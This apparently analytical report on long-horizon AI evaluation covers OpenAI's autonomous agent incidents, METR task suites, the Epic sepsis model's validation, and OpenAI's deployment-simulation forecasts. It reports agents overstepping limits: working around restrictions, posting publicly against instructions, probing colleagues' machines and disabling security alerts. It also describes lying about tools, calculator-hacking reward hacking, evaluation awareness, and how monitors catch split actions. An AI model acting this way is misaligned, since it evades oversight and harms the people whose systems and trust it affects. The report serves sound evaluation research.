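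Developers test conversations as well as single prompts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists extended multi-turn conversations among its checks before release. But "extended" could describe an escalation over five messages or a relationship with a chatbot over five months. These are different tests, so an evaluation report should give the number of messages and the period they covered.

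### OpenAI's long-running model

Agents that work alone for long periods raise the same problems, but no user is present to notice them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such case, involving an internal, general-purpose model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

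OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of its own staff and monitored what it did. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. For example, the model sometimes worked around restrictions that would have made earlier models stop and return to the user.

Conflicting instructions also caused trouble. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the contest's rules required posting them publicly on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure was harmless, but a company cannot withdraw information that strangers have read, and private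 customer data could have leaked the same way.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these, then built new evaluations from the failures it had seen so that the tests resembled real tasks in content and length. Without the contest incident, a test engineer would have had little reason to write a task in which a user's instruction contradicts a document the model reads later. OpenAI reports that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

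OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. It trained the model to retain them better, and says the resulting model kept to its intended behaviour for longer. This directly supports the idea that instructions fade, although OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect.

The other main change was to monitoring. Many safeguards judge one action at a time and block it, allow it or ask the user for approval. But a series of permitted actions can still produce a result that nobody would have approved. For example, the retailer might let its refund agent pay up to 50 euros without asking a manager. To close a complaint about a 200-euro coat, the agent could make four refunds of 50 euros, each within the limit. Catching this requires monitoring the agent's trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps it takes on a task. OpenAI built a monitor that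 does this and can pause the session so that the user can examine the work and decide whether to continue.

Monitors of this kind have to avoid false alarms, which accumulate over a long task just as harmful steps do. If a monitor checks an agent after each of 500 steps and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it will needlessly interrupt about 39 per cent of tasks. Users who have dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss a real one. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. A useful report on such a monitor would give the share of bad actions it caught and the number of interruptions per day of work.

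Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited internal access. By the time of the post, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

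Restarting on this evidence was reasonable for limited, monitored use, but the evidence would be too weak for a wide release. OpenAI tested the safeguards on tasks chosen because the model had failed them, and it had built the safeguards in response to those same failures. Good results therefore show that the safeguards work on known problems, but reveal much less about new ones. A stricter design would have split the incidents at random, built the monitor using one half and tested it on the other.

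The number of replayed tasks also matters, but OpenAI did not report it. Even if the monitor had caught all of 50 unwanted actions, its true miss rate for similar actions could still be as high as 6 per cent under the 3/n rule. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A replay without misbehaviour does not show whether the monitor would catch it, so the count should include only replays in which the model tried something unwanted.

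Actions labeled "low severity" could do more damage in other settings. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model started exploring its user's other machines and tried and failed to connect to some machines that belonged to other employees. Both outcomes were mild, but a tester should record what an action could have caused as well as what it did cause.

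All of this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders have no incident counts to check it against. The claim about the weeks after redeployment applies only to this model's limited internal use, not to the large group of agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier the same month.

In a later post, *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it is still expanding its tests to cover longer interactions. It acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that its monitors may miss some. Its staff also use models for research, so their experience may not carry over to other users. The post describes another misread instruction, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

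OpenAI has added a method that looks for failures before an incident occurs. It gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. When the agents find a gap in the existing tests, staff confirm it and turn it into a fixed evaluation. This can find failures that would be too rare or too harmful to wait for in real use. Because the agents deliberately search for unusual conditions, they have no natural way to estimate how often a failure will occur. OpenAI can get some information about frequency by replaying ordinary user traffic, but a simulated environment may contain small inconsistencies that change the model's behaviour.

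### Too few long tasks

Outside evaluators have had trouble finding tests long enough for the newest agents. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and an agent may need much less time or much more.

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete so many of the tasks that it could barely measure further progress. As of May, only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

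Five tasks provide little information about a model's success rate. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anything from 15 to 95 per cent. If it completes all five, the rate could still plausibly be as low as 55 per cent, because a model with that rate would complete all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Running the model 20 times on each task would give a precise estimate for those five tasks but little information about its performance on others.

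More tasks would help, but preparing them takes a lot of work. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300 different tasks and no failures to show that an agent completes at least 99 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Having one skilled person complete each task to establish its length would take 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. By then, the best agents might be able to complete longer tasks.

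METR was still using the 228-task suite in August 2026, when its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed the suite as current. The update came on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The figure of five long tasks therefore applies to the suite before this update.

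Models continued to improve rapidly where a program can check the answer, as in much coding, but the new tasks also showed, as the old ones could not, that they were weaker where success depends on judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long projects usually involve many such judgements, including which problem to work on next, so a suite of clear-cut tasks may overstate how well an agent will manage a long assignment.

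In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says he thinks this has already happened. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the length of the tasks that AI completed at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because their tasks must be possible to mark. His data also have a selection problem. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and if they are slow to trust an agent with longer ones, the recorded length will grow slowly even if the agent could do more.

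Neither set of figures measures safety. An agent can delete a colleague's files while completing a two-day task, and the run would still count as a success in a time-horizon measurement. Testers who already do long runs could also have a person or a separate monitor check the whole trajectory for unwanted actions and record the step at which each occurred. With enough runs, they could then see whether the risk per step stays constant or rises.

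## A sepsis prediction model in hospitals over several years

An AI system can also do a short, routine task for years while the people it serves change. The Epic Sepsis Model has scored hospital patients in the United States since 2018. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever, have many other causes.

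### What Epic sold

Epic Systems offered the model as part of its electronic record software, which many US hospitals use. The model reads a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the university, explains the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and that Michigan chose 6.

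By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic had developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan Medicine.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

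### The 2021 test at Michigan

The best-known independent test of the model is Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another.

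The AUROC was 0.63. The published totals also give the number of stays in each category at Michigan's threshold of 6:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 per cent. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis in which it gives no alert, 29,775 of 35,903, or 83 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of stays with an alert in which the patient had sepsis, 843 of 6,971, or 12 per cent, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

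The negative predictive value, the share of stays without an alert that had no sepsis, was 95 per cent. That is only two percentage points higher than for a model that never raised an alert, which would have scored 93 per cent because sepsis is uncommon.

Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most. The model flagged 38 hospital stays for every patient in this group.

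### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that each hospital has to tune the model before use, and that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one suits ordinary doctors and nurses. It also argued that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

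Michigan used this threshold for real alerts, and it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis cases than the 67 per cent already missed. It would not have improved the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Sepsis is so dangerous that a hospital might reasonably check 38 patients to help one, although the study could not show that the alerts would have changed anyone's treatment.

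The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis and learns nothing from the cases they miss. Singh considered Epic's definition less useful but did not think its analysis was wrong.

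The definition of sepsis can considerably change a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters, using three standard definitions. For the same patients and the same model scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may therefore come from how sepsis was defined rather than from the hospital.

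### More alerts during the pandemic

In spring 2020, nurses at Michigan reported that the number of sepsis alerts had become unmanageable. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, which Singh chaired, switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' data by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The number of patients had fallen by 35 per cent while alerts had risen by 43 per cent, so the share of patients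 with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

Part of this increase in the share occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only the original 953 alerts a day, or 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, or patients whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model used.

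It is harder to tell whether the model had become less accurate. Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts were right before the pandemic, as in Michigan's earlier data. A 43 per cent rise would bring the total to 143. If all the new alerts were false, the share of correct alerts would fall from 12 to 8 per cent. But COVID-19 can cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found viral sepsis in 28 per cent of stays by COVID-positive patients at five Massachusetts hospitals. If 28 per cent of the new alerts were for patients with viral sepsis, 24 of the 143 alerts would be right, and the share would rise to 17 per cent.

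The number of alerts therefore cannot show whether accuracy fell. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, called the alerts spurious and argued that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. Switching off the alerts was defensible whether or not accuracy fell, because the nurses had no time for them and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, which need different treatment from COVID-19.

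A simple chart of the share of patients with an alert could have given an earlier warning than the nurses did. The share stayed at 9 or 10 per cent in the eight weeks before the first case. It rose to 11 per cent in the week beginning 7 days after that case, then to 15 and 21 per cent in the next two weeks. The total number of alerts would have shown the change later, because it was still normal in the first of those three weeks, while the hospitals were emptying.

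### Telling poor transfer from drift

A model transfers poorly if it works less well in a new place than where its developer built it. The pandemic cannot have caused Michigan's low AUROC in 2018 and 2019, but that AUROC doesn't measure transfer alone, because the researchers changed the definition of sepsis as well as the hospital.

Comparing several hospitals in one study gives better evidence. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12 per cent, had the lowest AUROCs. A likely reason is that patients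 with sepsis stand out less when most patients are very ill.

Detecting drift requires comparing different times at one hospital. Kamran and colleagues studied the model at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020 and found an AUROC of 0.62, almost the same as the earlier 0.63. This does not rule out drift, because the two periods overlap and a few bad weeks in spring 2020 would hardly change an average over 27 months. Testers need to calculate accuracy by week or month to see a sudden change.

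Accuracy can also drift when the patients stay the same. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when a hospital changed its record software, because the new software stored the same measurements differently. In another example, US health authorities introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, and recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. Reported mortality among sepsis patients fell at the same time, probably because hospitals had begun to record milder cases. If a hospital had judged a model by these codes, the model's measured accuracy could have changed even though the model and the patients had not.

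### How treatment affects measured accuracy

Clinicians' decisions can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, which the model uses as input, and the score rises. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the high score counts as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input.

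Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay, first using every score up to discharge, then only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they removed scores that came after the first sign of treatment. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in severe illness, as a sign of treatment.

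| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no information. The problem affected most cases, because in 85 per cent of sepsis stays a sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria.

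An AUROC of 0.47 does not necessarily mean that the scores were worse than chance at any given moment. Early scores are based on less information. For sepsis patients, only the scores from before treatment counted, and treatment often began within hours. Untreated patients without sepsis kept all their scores until discharge, often several days later, so they had more chances of one high score. Even so, the large fall is strong evidence that much of the model's apparent performance came from information that clinicians had already acted on.

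Alerts can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge the model, making it look worse or better than it is. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff respond quickly and prevent 5 of those cases, only 15 alerts count as correct, and the model looks less accurate because its alerts helped patients. Alerts may also lead staff to order cultures and antibiotics for patients they would otherwise have left alone, and some definitions of sepsis use these orders as evidence of infection. If 10 more flagged patients count as sepsis cases for this reason, the model looks more accurate even though its predictions are no better.

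A hospital can remove the influence of alerts by running the model in shadow mode, where staff never see its scores. The scores can still reflect doctors' own suspicions, so the hospital also has to check the scores from before treatment began.

### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of one fixed formula, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To make the sites comparable, they found the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

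| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 still had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

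The sites still varied widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The 60 per cent also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

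All four systems were already showing the alerts to staff, so feedback could have inflated these results. A large effect is less likely because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch and the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. Using the definition of sepsis they had trained the model on, they found an AUROC of 0.89. It was no lower when they tested only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, and they concluded that the model was not significantly less accurate before clinicians recognized sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still depend partly on doctors'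 suspicions, though much less than version 1 did.

Easy cases also raise the overall figure. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is more relevant than the 0.89 for a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards. Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 came from admitted patients, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer scores.

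Better prediction does not guarantee fewer deaths, and neither study of version 2 measured its effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe one earlier study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. That study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to find them, so the odds may have fallen only because the hospital started recording milder cases.

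### Can hospitals check for themselves?

After the 2021 validation, Habib, Lin and Grant argued in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021) that external validation is important. According to Fierce Healthcare, their editorial called on health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate such models locally, as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals, reports that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Hospitals have also been slow to replace the old model. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The work involved may be one reason. Mass General Brigham had to match the new model's inputs to its own records and train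 it on about 250,000 encounters.

Local training should reduce poor transfer, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. Good results at Emory are then weaker evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital in another state, which makes local testing more important.

Small hospitals have too few cases to do this well, even if they can afford the staff. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in 24 weeks, or about two a week each. If a model caught 60 per cent of 51 cases at one hospital, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 73 per cent. A weekly check based on two cases would be almost useless. The larger study found no drift in its weekly results, but it ran from March to August and so missed most of the winter flu season.

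A small hospital can still chart the daily share of patients with an alert without establishing who had sepsis. It can also pool its results with similar hospitals to estimate accuracy, if they all use the same definition and report each site separately. It can give nurses an easy way to report problems, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend, and have someone on duty authorized to switch the alerts off.

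## Forecasting behaviour after release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently on current patients before any nurse sees its scores. Similarly, the developer of a language model can test it on past conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI gave new models the messages that users had sent to earlier ones. They used the counts of bad replies to forecast how each new model would behave in real use, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

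### How the method works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before.
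4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count how often each occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The graders are language models, and they judge only the final reply in each conversation. Their instructions have to stay the same, or a change in the measured rate could come from the grading.

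If the retailer did this with its support chatbot, it might take the transcript of a dispute about a coat and cut it off after the customer's seventh message. The new model would be given everything up to that point, including the old chatbot's replies, and would write the next reply, which would not be sent to the customer.

The counts can be used as a forecast because the selection is random. OpenAI also has a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, built from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, but it warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. If a model fails on 20 per cent of prompts chosen for their difficulty, users might encounter the failure once in a thousand replies or once in a million.

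### The data and the three checks

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment, and most of the others were misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results.

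Williams and colleagues checked the method in three ways:

- **Missed categories:** did an audit after release find an important kind of failure that was not on the list?
- **Direction of change:** did each known failure become more or less common, as forecast?
- **Accuracy of rates:** how close was the forecast rate to the real one?

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the main forecasts after the release, but without knowing the results. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

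After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its comparisons. In one, it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 267.7. Both mistakes had made the new method look better than it was, and the paper reports the corrected results.

### Direction of change

Nine categories had a matching Challenging Prompts test, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

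Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the results could not show whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 9 out of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Counting the extremism cases is still fair, because the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the difficult prompts did not detect the increase.

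For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. These errors matter less because small changes are less important and random variation can easily reverse them.

It is easier to forecast whether a rate will rise or fall than to forecast the exact rate, because an error that affects the simulations of both models largely cancels out when the two are compared. For harassment, the simulated rate was 27.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5 and 38.6 for GPT-5.1. The real rate for GPT-5.1 was 70.4, far above the forecast, but the forecast correctly indicated a rise.

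### Accuracy of the rates

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, that would mean a real rate of 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation arises because certain failures are always much more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

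Assuming no change is therefore a better test of the method. This table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
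| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer than the old rate in the first three rows and further off in the other four. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the score for assuming no change.

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. For a rare failure with forecast rate p and real rate r, the average penalty per reply is approximately p − r ln p, which is smallest when p equals r. With one point equal to a hundred-thousandth, the simulation scored 97 points better than the no-change assumption on lying about tools, but 100 points worse on fabricated facts and 57 worse on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories together changed the total by only about 5 points, so the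 overall result depends mostly on those three.

This score also gives more weight to common failures, regardless of how serious they are. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 when the real rate was 4.6, but that category changed the comparison by about 1 point. A developer would probably care more about extremist propaganda than about needless requests for confirmation.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. In the 9 steadier categories, it was closer in only 3. The first comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was bound to be wrong by at least that factor. A developer cannot pick out these categories before release, because it does not yet know which rates will change. The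 result still suggests that the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by multiplying the old real rate by the simulated change. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this would have given about 54 per 100,000, closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the published forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, it would have been less accurate than the published forecast, giving 81 when the forecast was 92 and the real rate was 110.

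The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21. If OpenAI had planned to delay the release for any rate above 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have wrongly indicated that the release could go ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the errors came from

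A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, for example in how its tools respond, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own users.

Let A be the simulated rate using GPT-5.2's conversations, B the simulated rate using GPT-5.4's conversations, and C the real rate for GPT-5.4. The whole error is then

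A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B use the same model and the same simulation, so A/B measures the effect of using old conversations. B and C both involve GPT-5.4's own users, so B/C measures the effect of an unrealistic simulation. If A/B is one half and B/C is 2, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from that serving ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

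That is encouraging, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but cannot know what people will ask next month. However, this breakdown covers only the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which were released about three months apart. A larger change in the product could make old conversations much less useful for forecasting.

A developer can check part of this before release by running the old model on its own old conversations. If the simulated rate of a failure is far below the rate already measured in real use, the forecast for the new model deserves little trust.

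Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations. They caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

### Failures missing from the list

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the audit to find it before the real release.

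This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single, fairly common failure that the team already knew about. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so they had no other case to test the audit on.

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers calculated that they could rule out any new kind that occurs in about 2.9 or more of every 100,000 conversations. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5 per cent. If there were ten kinds of failure at that rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 5 per cent.

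The calculation assumes that the audit detects every type of failure that appears at least 10 times. This is hard to verify, since nobody has a full list of the failures in 700,000 conversations. Researchers could test this by planting 10 examples each of several invented failures and counting how many of those failures the audit detects.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond to a model. This kind of search has to wait until the model is released, because nobody responds to a simulated reply.

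### Whether a model can recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluations. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research describes an early case in which a model mentioned a possible test about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. He saw stronger signs in OpenAI's later o3 model, and some alignment training at least doubled them.

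Old conversations should make a test harder to recognise because real people wrote the messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with conventional tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test. They also used automated monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen.

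| Source | Classed as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

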